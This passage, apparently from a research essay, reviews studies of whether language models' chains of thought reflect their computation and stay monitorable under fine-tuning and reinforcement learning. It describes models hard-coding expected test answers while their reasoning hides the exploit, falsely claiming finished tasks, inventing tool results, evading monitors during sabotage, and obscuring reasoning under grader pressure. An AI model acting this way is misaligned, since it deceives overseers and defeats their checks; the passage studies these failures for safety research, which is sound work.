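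One possible reason is that the monitor accepted a plausible justification in the reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The choice of monitor may matter too. AISI warns that models from the same family can have similar blind spots, and both models here came from OpenAI. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

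The two percentages also don't show whether the monitor became worse at telling violations from acceptable behaviour, because they count only missed violations. A monitor that flags fewer runs will miss more violations but raise fewer false alarms. We would need the false-alarm rate to tell how much of the change came from lower accuracy and how much from a higher threshold for flagging.

Exame also mentions tests in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not, and thezvi notes that monitors with access to both can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. A developer could use both set-ups, with one monitor judging the log alone, another judging the log with the reasoning, and a person reviewing every run that either monitor flags. On the runs in AISI's comparison, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations but raised more false alarms. In some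 of its successful attacks, GPT-6 Astra wrote no reasoning, so the monitors would have had only the tool calls to judge.

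## Does fine-tuning on reasoning text teach the reasoning or its form?

Language models learn to write long chains of thought partly by imitation. Training a reasoning model typically begins with supervised fine-tuning on example reasoning and correct answers, according to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026). Developers also train small "student" models on traces from a larger "teacher" model, and the students can pick up the teacher's tendency to write more than it needs. A student might learn to carry out the steps the traces describe, or it might learn to write similar text while reaching its answers in some other way.

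### What the loss leaves open

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$, where $q$ is a question and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the example text. Suppose the question is 36 + 59, and the example text describes adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 95. If the text has 20 tokens and the network assigns each a probability of 0.9, the loss is $-20 \log 0.9 \approx 2.1$.

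Suppose two networks both assign these probabilities, so both have a loss of 2.1. Network A gets its answer from the digits it has just written. Network B computes 95 in a single pass, by the two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced, and would do so without the written steps. If the tens line were edited to read 8 instead of 9, A would answer 85 and B would still answer 95. This difference doesn't affect the loss, because the training examples contain only correct sums.

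Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, write the objective, which training maximises, as two terms:

$$\log p(\text{trace}, \text{answer} \mid q) = \log p(\text{trace} \mid q) + \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{trace}, q).$$

The second term lets the network use both the question and the trace to predict the answer. Training therefore does not penalise a network for bypassing the trace and predicting the answer directly from the question.

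This shows only that a gap is possible. A network like B can exist only if the problem can be solved in a single pass. In one of Pengmei and colleagues' tasks, the network had to follow a chain of facts, such as where Alice works, where that company has its headquarters and which country that city is in. Networks that had to answer at once got none of the test questions right, while networks that wrote the steps got all of them. The loss leaves the choice of computation open mainly for problems that the network could solve with or without using the written steps.

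Filtering training examples by their answers doesn't close the gap either. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a teacher model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, and the developers keep the examples whose answer matches the known one. If the teacher followed a correct hint without mentioning it, the example is kept. The same limit applies to tool traces. Agents A and B in the previous section left identical logs for different reasons, so a student would get the same loss and the same updates from either log.

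### Traces from the wrong maze

One way to test what a model learns from reasoning examples is to corrupt the reasoning and see whether training still works. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each trace has a line for every cell the algorithm adds to its list of cells to explore and every cell it finishes with, so a program can check whether each step is legal.

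They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They trained some networks on solutions alone, some on correct traces followed by solutions, and some on swapped traces followed by solutions. A swapped trace is the search from a different maze, but the solution after it is correct for the maze given. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with the traces written out in English. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved. Wilson and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the other two kinds can contain them.

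| Model and training mazes | Traces in training | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380M, Wilson | none | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 380M, Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 380M, Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| 380M, Searchformer | correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| 380M, Searchformer | swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
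| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | none | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training the small networks on swapped traces worked about as well as training them on correct ones, and much better on looped mazes. None of the traces these networks wrote was a valid search of the maze they were given.

This result is stranger than the private code that Levy and colleagues warn about, in which the tokens carry the state of the computation but don't mean what they seem to. Because the swapped pairings are random, a network that fits them well should write a search unrelated to its maze, so the tokens would carry no information about the maze, even in a private code. Anything the network works out about the maze would then have to be carried in its activations. Perhaps the long text helps by giving the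 network more positions at which to compute, or perhaps the network learns from the traces how coordinates and distances relate, which is useful for any maze. Training on the same number of meaningless tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

The benefit from swapped traces did not carry over to Qwen3-8B. Swapped traces did no better than solutions alone on most mazes and far worse on the drunkard's-walk ones, although Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results for this model as largely consistent with the others. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78% to 99%, and every correct answer there came with a valid trace. The finding that a model can learn to solve mazes while writing searches of other mazes did carry over to this pretrained model, which solved 98% of Wilson mazes that way.

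When the small networks trained on correct traces solved a maze, the trace was valid 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the kind of maze. Counting failed attempts too, only about 40% of their traces were free of errors. Among correct answers, valid traces became rarer as the mazes got harder. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 88% of correct answers came with a valid trace on mazes as hard as those in training, compared with 52% on the hardest mazes. A single illegal step makes a trace invalid, so some invalid traces may still have helped the network. A network can also ignore a correct search, so validity doesn't measure whether the network depended on the trace.

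Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that relying on reasoning text for safety monitoring is unwise. The evidence better supports their more careful claim that such text need not have a meaning people can interpret. They deliberately mismatched the questions and the reasoning, whereas ordinary training data pairs most questions with reasoning about those questions.

### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

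In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged more realistic examples. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions to maths problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and then on damaged versions of the same texts. For the wrong-answer condition, they instead used a similar number of traces with wrong final answers. Accuracy is the average over four maths benchmarks, and the last column shows each loss relative to the 9.6-point gain from training on correct traces.

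| Training traces | Accuracy | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 56.7% | |
| correct | 66.3% | |
| wrong final answers | 63.1% | 33% |
| half of the digits random | 64.2% | 22% |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0% | 45% |
| all digits random | 2.7% | all |
| sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 34% |
| two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% | 95% |
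| all steps shuffled | 56.1% | all |
| all steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | all |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. Damaging the order of the steps was clearly worse than damaging their content. But a loss of three or four points, though small next to 66% accuracy, is a third or more of the gain from training. The smaller differences are also noisy. Accuracy was 62.3% after removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences but 65.9% after removing half.

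The digit results may have a simple explanation in which content still matters. If 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, and each of the nine wrong digits with probability 0.07. A model that learns these probabilities and picks the most likely digit will still calculate correctly. If all the digits are random, every digit has probability 0.1, the examples contain no arithmetic to learn, and accuracy collapses. The model was also able to do arithmetic before this training, so the examples only had to leave that skill intact.

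The clearest evidence that students copy form is how they wrote after training. Before training, the model's answers to the AIME competition problems contained none of the words that Li and colleagues counted as signs of reflection, such as "wait" and "alternatively". After training on correct traces, they contained an average of 261. The models trained on shuffled steps used such words even more, although their accuracy had not improved. More than 92% of their responses began with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Such a word is therefore not evidence that the model has found a mistake, at least in a model that learned its style from examples.

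### Faithfulness before and after training

Neither experiment measures whether ordinary fine-tuning makes a model rely less on what it writes. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) applied versions of Lanham and colleagues' truncation, filler and paraphrase tests before and after fine-tuning. The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the training sets covered medical exams, common sense and school mathematics.

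After Llama was fine-tuned on one of the medical datasets or on common-sense questions, its answers generally stayed the same more often when its chain of thought was cut short or replaced with filler. Lobo and colleagues interpret this as a decline in faithfulness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. The paper's abstract reports an average decrease in faithfulness across four datasets, but most of it seems to come from Llama, the smallest model.

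Except in mathematics, the training examples contained answers without any reasoning, so the study mainly shows what happens when a model gets no practice at writing its steps. One medical question described a man with a painful eye and referred to a photograph that the model couldn't see. Before training, Llama described an ulcer in the missing photograph, diagnosed herpes simplex and then chose herpes zoster. After training, it restated the symptoms in step after step, each time adding, "This is a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately." Cutting such a text short can hardly change the answer, because it contains no reasoning to remove. (In the same year, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tried fine-tuning to raise faithfulness, with mixed results.)

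Pengmei and colleagues trained 12-layer networks from scratch on artificial facts about 1,000 entities and tracked the relation between trace and answer throughout training. In one task, the question is which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is tallest, the trace lists their heights as 65, 72 and 68, and the answer is Bob. The training data included individual facts about the entities in the test questions, but no such comparisons involving them.

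They define an unfaithfulness gap as the share of correct answers minus the share of responses in which both trace and answer are correct. If 60% of answers are correct and 45% of responses have both parts correct, the gap is 15 points. In the comparison and sorting tasks, the gap was near zero at first, when the network could produce neither correct traces nor correct answers. It widened as the network began to give correct answers after wrong traces, and later closed. With more entities to compare or sort, the gap grew larger and closed later.

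This suggests that mismatches in a fine-tuned model may sometimes occur because training stopped too early. Pengmei and colleagues trained for up to 200,000 steps of 256 examples each, about 51 million examples counting repeats, whereas Li and colleagues used a few thousand. But a pretrained model starts with most of the skills it needs, so it may not go through the same phases.

The closing gap also shows less than the word "unfaithfulness" implies, because it only compares whether the trace is correct with whether the answer is correct. Pengmei and colleagues tested which activations the final answer depended on. In the chain-of-facts task, the answer depended on a clear sequence of steps. In comparison and sorting, the networks that wrote traces showed no clear dependence on particular tokens. So even when the trace and the answer are both correct, the network may not have used the steps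 in the trace to reach the answer. A fourth task produced the opposite mismatch, correct steps followed by a wrong answer, which the gap doesn't count. The network had to name the one entity that meets two conditions. It wrote correct intermediate steps for 93% of the test questions but named the right entity for 1%.

Newer work on distilled models also gives mixed evidence. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compared a student model before and after one recipe for medical distillation. Its answers improved, but its reasoning steps became less reliable. Hedged wording still helped identify the doubtful steps within a chain of thought, but it did not reflect the overall decline. The audit checked whether the steps were factually correct, and a model can still reach its answer through a false step.

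Some evidence suggests that student models learn to use reasoning as well as write it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the traces of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. When both models read 128 of the teacher's traces, the student attended to the same sentences as the teacher more often after training than before. However, the sentences a model attends to may still have little effect on its answer. Boppana and colleagues' probe results for the small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 also suggest that those models needed the reasoning text.

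Valmeekam, Li, Pengmei and their colleagues all trained models on reasoning without tool calls, so their results apply to agent logs only by analogy. Unlike those models, an agent that copies only the form of a search still gets a real result back, and that result may correct it.

### Reasons written for a known answer

Some training traces don't record how their writer reached the answer, because the writer already had it. In STaR, introduced by Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, a model attempts questions with known answers and is trained on the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. When the model fails, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes a justification, which becomes a training example with the hint removed. Such an example is much like a failed hint test, because a supplied answer shaped the reasoning and nothing in the text shows this.

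*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) used a simpler version as one of its baselines. GPT-5-mini received 2,674 questions with their target answers and wrote a concise account of the steps leading to each answer. It produced usable traces for 90% of the questions within two attempts. Each trace had to begin with "Okay,", which makes it sound like someone starting to think, although the model already had the answer.

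If $a$ is the answer and $r$ the reasoning written to fit it, the reasoning in such a training set has the distribution

$$p(r \mid q) = \sum_a p(a \mid q)\, p(r \mid q, a).$$

Training on reasoning written by a model that already knew the answer encourages the student to settle on an answer early and use the text to defend it. Suppose GPT-5-mini has seen the diagnosis and begins a medical trace, "Okay, the white spots in the cheeks point to measles." The student sees only the question, so to predict the word "measles" it has to favour that diagnosis before it has written any reasoning. This follows from the training objective, but how far it happens in practice would have to be measured, for example by probing the student's answer before its first sentence. Reasoning written without the answer can also name a conclusion early, though its writer had to reach that conclusion unaided.

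Reasoning written after the answer has become more attractive because many developers hide their models' chains of thought. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to reconstruct the missing reasoning from the question and the visible response. The paper tests this on MiMo, an open model whose real reasoning is available for comparison. It also notes that a rise in the student model's accuracy doesn't establish that the reconstruction recovered the original reasoning.

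*TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer and writes new reasoning in a style natural to the student's model family, without trying to recover the teacher's original trace. It cites earlier work in which students learned better from synthetic traces than from answers alone and, in some settings, better than from the teacher's real traces. A text can therefore be good training material without describing how any model reached the answer. Developers who select traces by how accurate they make the student will keep such texts, and the student will learn to write like them.

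### Moving written steps into the weights

Training can also make written steps unnecessary. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain kind may need real multi-step reasoning to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next by pattern completion. If all the examples contain written steps, the model will keep writing them after it no longer needs them.

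Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, do this deliberately, to make models cheaper to run. They start with two copies of Qwen3. The teacher copy reads the question and the first part of a reasoning trace, while the student copy reads only the question. The student writes a response, and training pulls its prediction for each token towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, z_{\le \alpha m}, y_{<t})\big).$$

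Here $y$ is the student's own text, $z$ is a trace of $m$ tokens, and $\alpha$ is the share of the trace that only the teacher sees. The penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \| \pi_T)$ is the average of $\log(\pi_S/\pi_T)$ over the student's predictions. If the student is split evenly between 18 and 20, and the teacher, which has read the working, gives 18 a probability of 0.99, the penalty is $0.5 \log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.6$. To reduce it, the student has to give 18 a higher probability without seeing the working.

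The results for the 4-billion-parameter model depended on the task:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | School maths: accuracy | Tokens | Graph colouring: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
| Teacher, with full reasoning | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| Student, whole trace hidden ($\alpha = 1$) | 92% | about 290 | 12% | 70 |

On school maths, the student came close to the teacher's accuracy with about 290 tokens per response, compared with the teacher's 2,300. That was slightly more than the student wrote before training. An answer alone needs only a few tokens, so the responses probably still contain working. The student may have learned to write a shorter solution rather than to do the reasoning in its weights, and most of the teacher's text may never have been necessary.

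In graph colouring, the model has to assign colours so that no two connected points match, which usually requires trying options and backtracking. On this task, the student that had to do without the trace wrote very little and did worse than before training, as we would expect from the serial-depth argument. The result also qualifies the paper's premise that the correctness of a trace has no causal connection with the correctness of the answer, because the student evidently needed some written steps, whether or not all of them were correct.

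Hiding 30% to 70% of the trace worked best on this task. Those students beat the teacher by four or five points and wrote half to two thirds as much. But the student learns to write as if the beginning of the reasoning were already on the page, so a reader may see text that starts from conclusions the student never states. If an agent learned to repair code this way, and the hidden part included the decision to hard-code the expected answers, its chain of thought could begin with how to lay out the lookup table.

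## What does rewarding only the outcome do to the written reasoning?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own reasoning instead of from examples. An outcome reward doesn't measure whether that reasoning accurately describes the computation, so its effect on the text depends on how the training update divides credit for a success among the tokens.

### One reward for every token

*F-GRPO* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt. Attempt $i$ typically gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 (or −1) if it isn't. In its simplest form, the policy-gradient update then changes the weights $\theta$ by

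$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R}) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid q, y_{i,<t}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, and $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The factor $R_i - \bar{R}$ doesn't depend on $t$, so every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame.

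Suppose the coding agent tries eight times to fix `parse_price`, and two of the attempts pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so the factor is +0.75 for every token of the two successes and −0.25 for every token of the six failures. One success contains a paragraph about European price formats that had no influence on the edit. The other hard-codes the expected answer after a diagnosis that sounds genuine. The update makes both edits more likely, as well as the irrelevant paragraph and the misleading diagnosis.

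Over many attempts, some of this cancels out, because the irrelevant paragraph also appears in failures. On average, the push on a step $a$ after the text $s$ is proportional to its advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. This is the quantity Du and colleagues measured, except that $Q$ and $V$ are now the chances of a correct result. Training makes a step more common if it raises the chance of success and less common if it lowers it, and has no average effect on a step that makes no difference.

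If a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning, training should preserve the steps the model needs, because attempts without them earn less reward. But training can also preserve useless steps, because dropping them doesn't increase the reward. These leftovers are called vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that remain in a species after they have lost their function.

### Steps that outlive their use

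A written step can lose its function during training. Suppose that early in training, a model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time when it writes out a step and 30% of the time when it doesn't, and that it writes the step in half of its attempts. Its overall accuracy is 45%, so the step has an advantage of +0.15 and becomes more common. The same updates also improve the model's ability to answer directly from the prompt, because they adjust the probabilities of the answer tokens. Once the model is right 90% of the time with or without the step, the advantage is zero. If it writes the step in 95% of attempts by then, it will probably keep writing it.

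Researchers saw something like this in a model they had trained to approve or reject loan applications under a hidden rule. When they made the model answer without any reasoning, its decisions were mostly the same.

An outcome reward can also favour leaving out the real reason. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. A model that mentions income in its reasoning will tend to argue for rejecting these applicants, and it will lose the reward. If it writes about credit history instead, its answer can follow the shortcut path, which can learn the odd rule. Omitting income then has a positive advantage, so training makes the text less informative even though nobody scored it.

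A flawed reward may also not encourage the model to describe what it is doing. In Jia and colleagues' code-repair task, plain outcome training raised the pass rate on visible tests to nearly 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%, because the model used lookup tables of expected answers. The chain of thought disclosed the lookup table much less often than it did under the alternative training methods. Chen and colleagues, whose hint experiment appeared earlier, also found that when models had learned to exploit a flawed reward, the exploit seldom appeared in their written reasoning. A model can probably copy an answer into a table without working anything out in writing, so disclosing the table does not help it get the reward.

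### Does the answer depend on the text after training?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with no earlier training of this kind, and measured its reasoning before and after. To measure causal importance, they used a version of Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, recording the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to its eventual answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning. They compared this with the probability $p_T$ after all $T$ tokens:

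$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. It is close to 0 when a model assigns its answer about the same probability before the reasoning as after it.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, so the results don't show a general decline. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and it tended to fall where the improvement was smaller. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of the tasks without reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On the tasks where causal importance had ended very low, direct training worked about as well or better. This is what we would expect if the reasoning on those tasks was vestigial or had never mattered.

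Their other measure, sufficiency, fell on 17 tasks. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the reasoning with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. Yu and colleagues call this test permissive because reasoning can pass with steps missing. The test can also be too strict. "Rotate the matrix, then delete the second row" may be an accurate account of the work, but a reader who hasn't seen the matrix can't get the answer from it.

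In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on counting, spatial and, in some runs, geometry questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.1 for the format alone. Accuracy rose during training, but the reasoning was less often both correct and consistent with the final answer. For instance, the reasoning might conclude that the left side of an object faces the camera, while the final answer is the right side. Adding misleading captions and false reasoning to the training data made the model more robust to misleading captions but didn't stop this decline.

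Zhao and colleagues call this measure faithfulness but acknowledge that it tests only whether the stated conclusion matches the answer. They also report that results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between choices of training data. Still, an answer that contradicts the written reasoning is a clear sign that something else produced it. The reasoning may not have been necessary. In five published models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point, suppressing the reasoning never lowered accuracy on a benchmark by more than 2.3 points, and in one case raised it by 6 points.

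### Scoring a monitor

Other researchers ask whether a monitor can still learn what it needs from the text, whether or not the answer depends on it. OpenAI published a broad set of tests for this in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, divide them into three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint or a patient's own diagnosis, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
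- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions. To calculate a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels, for example, a model must use one of three routes through relativity theory. If the answer is right, the monitor should find one of those routes in the text.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that the researchers can establish without the reasoning. If an impossible coding task ends with all tests passing, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect it.

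The basic score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 runs. The monitor flags 16 of these and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 honest runs. The rates are 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin flip scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose this score because the rate of cheating differs between models and changes as a model trains. If the model above cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs and the monitor kept the same two rates, the score would stay at 0.72. The F1 score, a common alternative, would drop from 0.73 to 0.24 even though neither the monitor nor the text had become worse.

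Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model that guesses among four options picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of the 85 points, or 71%. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers gets a sensitivity of 1, and one that flags 50% gets $0.50/0.71 \approx 0.71$. The final score multiplies sensitivity by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs without the hint and one for hinted runs that ended in another answer. If both rates are 0.9, the second monitor scores 0.64.

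### Monitorability as training continues

Guan and colleagues applied these tests to successive versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, during large reinforcement-learning runs. In both runs, average monitorability rose at first and then stayed mostly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. Monitorability largely followed the length of the chain of thought. They conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't meaningfully reduce monitorability at this scale, but stress that they have only two runs. The monitor also came from OpenAI, which may have made the models' text easier for it to interpret.

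They also give reasons why the result might not last. A limit on length, including the size of the context window, rewards a model for compressing its reasoning, and ordinary prose is not the most compact way to write it. They found another weakness in tests with broken tools. A model needs no reasoning to falsely claim that it finished such a task, and in some runs the text gave the monitor nothing to detect.

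Chen and colleagues had also seen an early improvement that later levelled off. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined when this happens. They trained two small models that could already write long reasoning, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, with rewards only for accuracy and format. Most of their tests used hints, and the score was the product of the two rates. Averaged over both models and several kinds of test question, it changed like this:

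| Training data | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column takes the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so random variation alone would make it positive, and the 0.06 for science is hard to interpret. The gains from instruction-following data, which rewards a model for meeting explicit constraints, are larger and more convincing. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of training on such data after other training, the R1-distilled model's best score rose from 0.42 to 0.57.

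The gain doesn't seem to come from greater reliance on the reasoning. Checkpoints with higher scores attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering, and tended to attend less to the reasoning when answering. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by sticking closely to the prompt, including the hint, while its reasoning has little effect on the answer. In a separate test, they swapped the conclusion at the end of a draft and checked whether the answer followed. The results are somewhat reassuring for Qwen3-4B, because checkpoints that did better on this test mostly had higher monitorability. The relation was less consistent for the other model.

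Harder test questions had lower scores. This doesn't contradict the serial-depth argument, because a model can follow a hint without working through the question.

| Study | Models | What it measured | Result under outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | whether the answer changes when the reasoning is cut short | fell on 19 of 40 tasks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | whether correct reasoning agrees with the answer | generally fell |
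| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, R1-distilled 1.5B | whether a monitor detects the influence of a hint | rose early, then changed little |
| Guan and colleagues | o3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | whether a monitor detects influences, solution routes and misbehaviour | rose early, then mostly level |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model can become more likely to mention a hint while needing its reasoning less. The studies also started with different kinds of models. Yu, Zhao and their colleagues began with models that had no special training in reasoning and gave them many tasks that need little of it. Such tasks give a model many chances to use the shortcut path, so these results are weaker evidence about a frontier model working on a long coding problem.

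### Weak points in the monitorability tests

Critics who reran some of OpenAI's published tests in August 2026 found problems with each kind of test. The intervention tests drop every question on which the hint has too little effect. With three models distilled from R1, about 16% of the GPQA questions remained on average, and at most 5% of a set of mathematics problems. The remaining questions also differ between models, so the models' scores are hard to compare. Keeping the questions with weak effects makes the test too easy. If a hint raises the share of hinted answers from 30% to 31%, a monitor needs to flag only one in 31 of those answers to get full marks.

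In process tests, a correct solution lowers the text's score if the experts didn't list it. These tests also have no true negatives, because a model that gives a wrong answer may still have used a listed method and made a mistake.

The outcome-property tests come closest to measuring what a monitor is for, but their labels can be wrong. OpenAI makes a coding task "impossible" by taking a known solution and requiring one that is many times shorter or faster. In one task the limit was 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program of 93. The test labels this as cheating, so a monitor that correctly finds nothing wrong loses points. In another task the model decided that a 20-character limit must be a typo and changed it to 2,000. Whether that is cheating is debatable. When the critics counted only clear cases, the score on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 points.

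These problems affect measurements taken over the course of training. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at coding, so it will honestly solve more of the "impossible" tasks, and measured monitorability could fall even if the model writes just as openly. Which questions a hint works on also changes as the model improves. Guan and colleagues saw this in the o3 run, where the monitorability score for deliberate underperformance dropped as the behaviour nearly disappeared. They attribute the drop to noise that their filter failed to remove.

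### Invented tool calls

Rewarding results can also affect the tool calls that an agent writes. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests that each required one of 296 tools, but gave them either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the request couldn't be met. If a model instead made up a function, such as `get_current_time`, and its output, another language model counted this as a tool hallucination.

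They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks, once with a reasoning step before each call and once without. They then tried two remedies on the version that reasons:

| Version of the model | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
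| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after training to prefer honest responses | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The rate also rose steadily during training on school mathematics alone, so practice in calling tools can't fully explain the increase. How well the model followed instructions in general hardly changed. The increase fits Transluce's hypothesis that rewarding only correct answers doesn't reward a model for saying that it can't do something.

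Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to reasoning, because the two training runs differed only in the reasoning step. But reward also rose more in the run with reasoning, by 0.23 rather than 0.06, so some of the extra hallucination may come from how far training had moved the model. Comparing the two versions at equal reward would help separate these effects. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, with no further training, raised the hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool. Reasoning therefore seems to increase hallucination by itself, though the size of the effect varies considerably.

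They also tested whether linear classifiers could tell hallucinated responses from correct ones using the mathematics-trained model's activations. In the late layers, the classifiers were a little over 64% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is too weak to reliably block invented calls before they happen.

The preference training in the last row used pairs of responses to teach the model to admit that a tool was missing rather than make up a result, and to call the tool rather than refuse when it was present. Hallucinations fell by about a third, but almost half of the gain in reward disappeared. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes the agent less useful, which is a lot to infer from one prompt and one round of preference training. They did not try including requests with missing tools in the reinforcement learning and rewarding the model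 for saying that the tool was missing.

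## What happens when training scores the visible text?

Besides wanting a model's work to be right, developers may want it to keep private data out of its answers or to stop flattering users. They can train for this by adding a reward term that depends on the text. The term can come from a simple string match or from a grader, which here means a second language model that scores the text.

The effect of training on the chain of thought depends on which part of the text the grader receives. Suppose a developer wants the coding agent to stop hard-coding expected answers, and a grader subtracts a point whenever the text mentions looking them up. If the grader receives the whole transcript, the agent loses a point for writing in its chain of thought that it plans to look them up. If the grader receives only the agent's final report to the user, writing that plan in the chain of thought doesn't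 directly lower the score.

In the experiments behind OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that when the reward depends on the reasoning, strong training pressure can remove the signs of a behaviour from the text without removing the behaviour.

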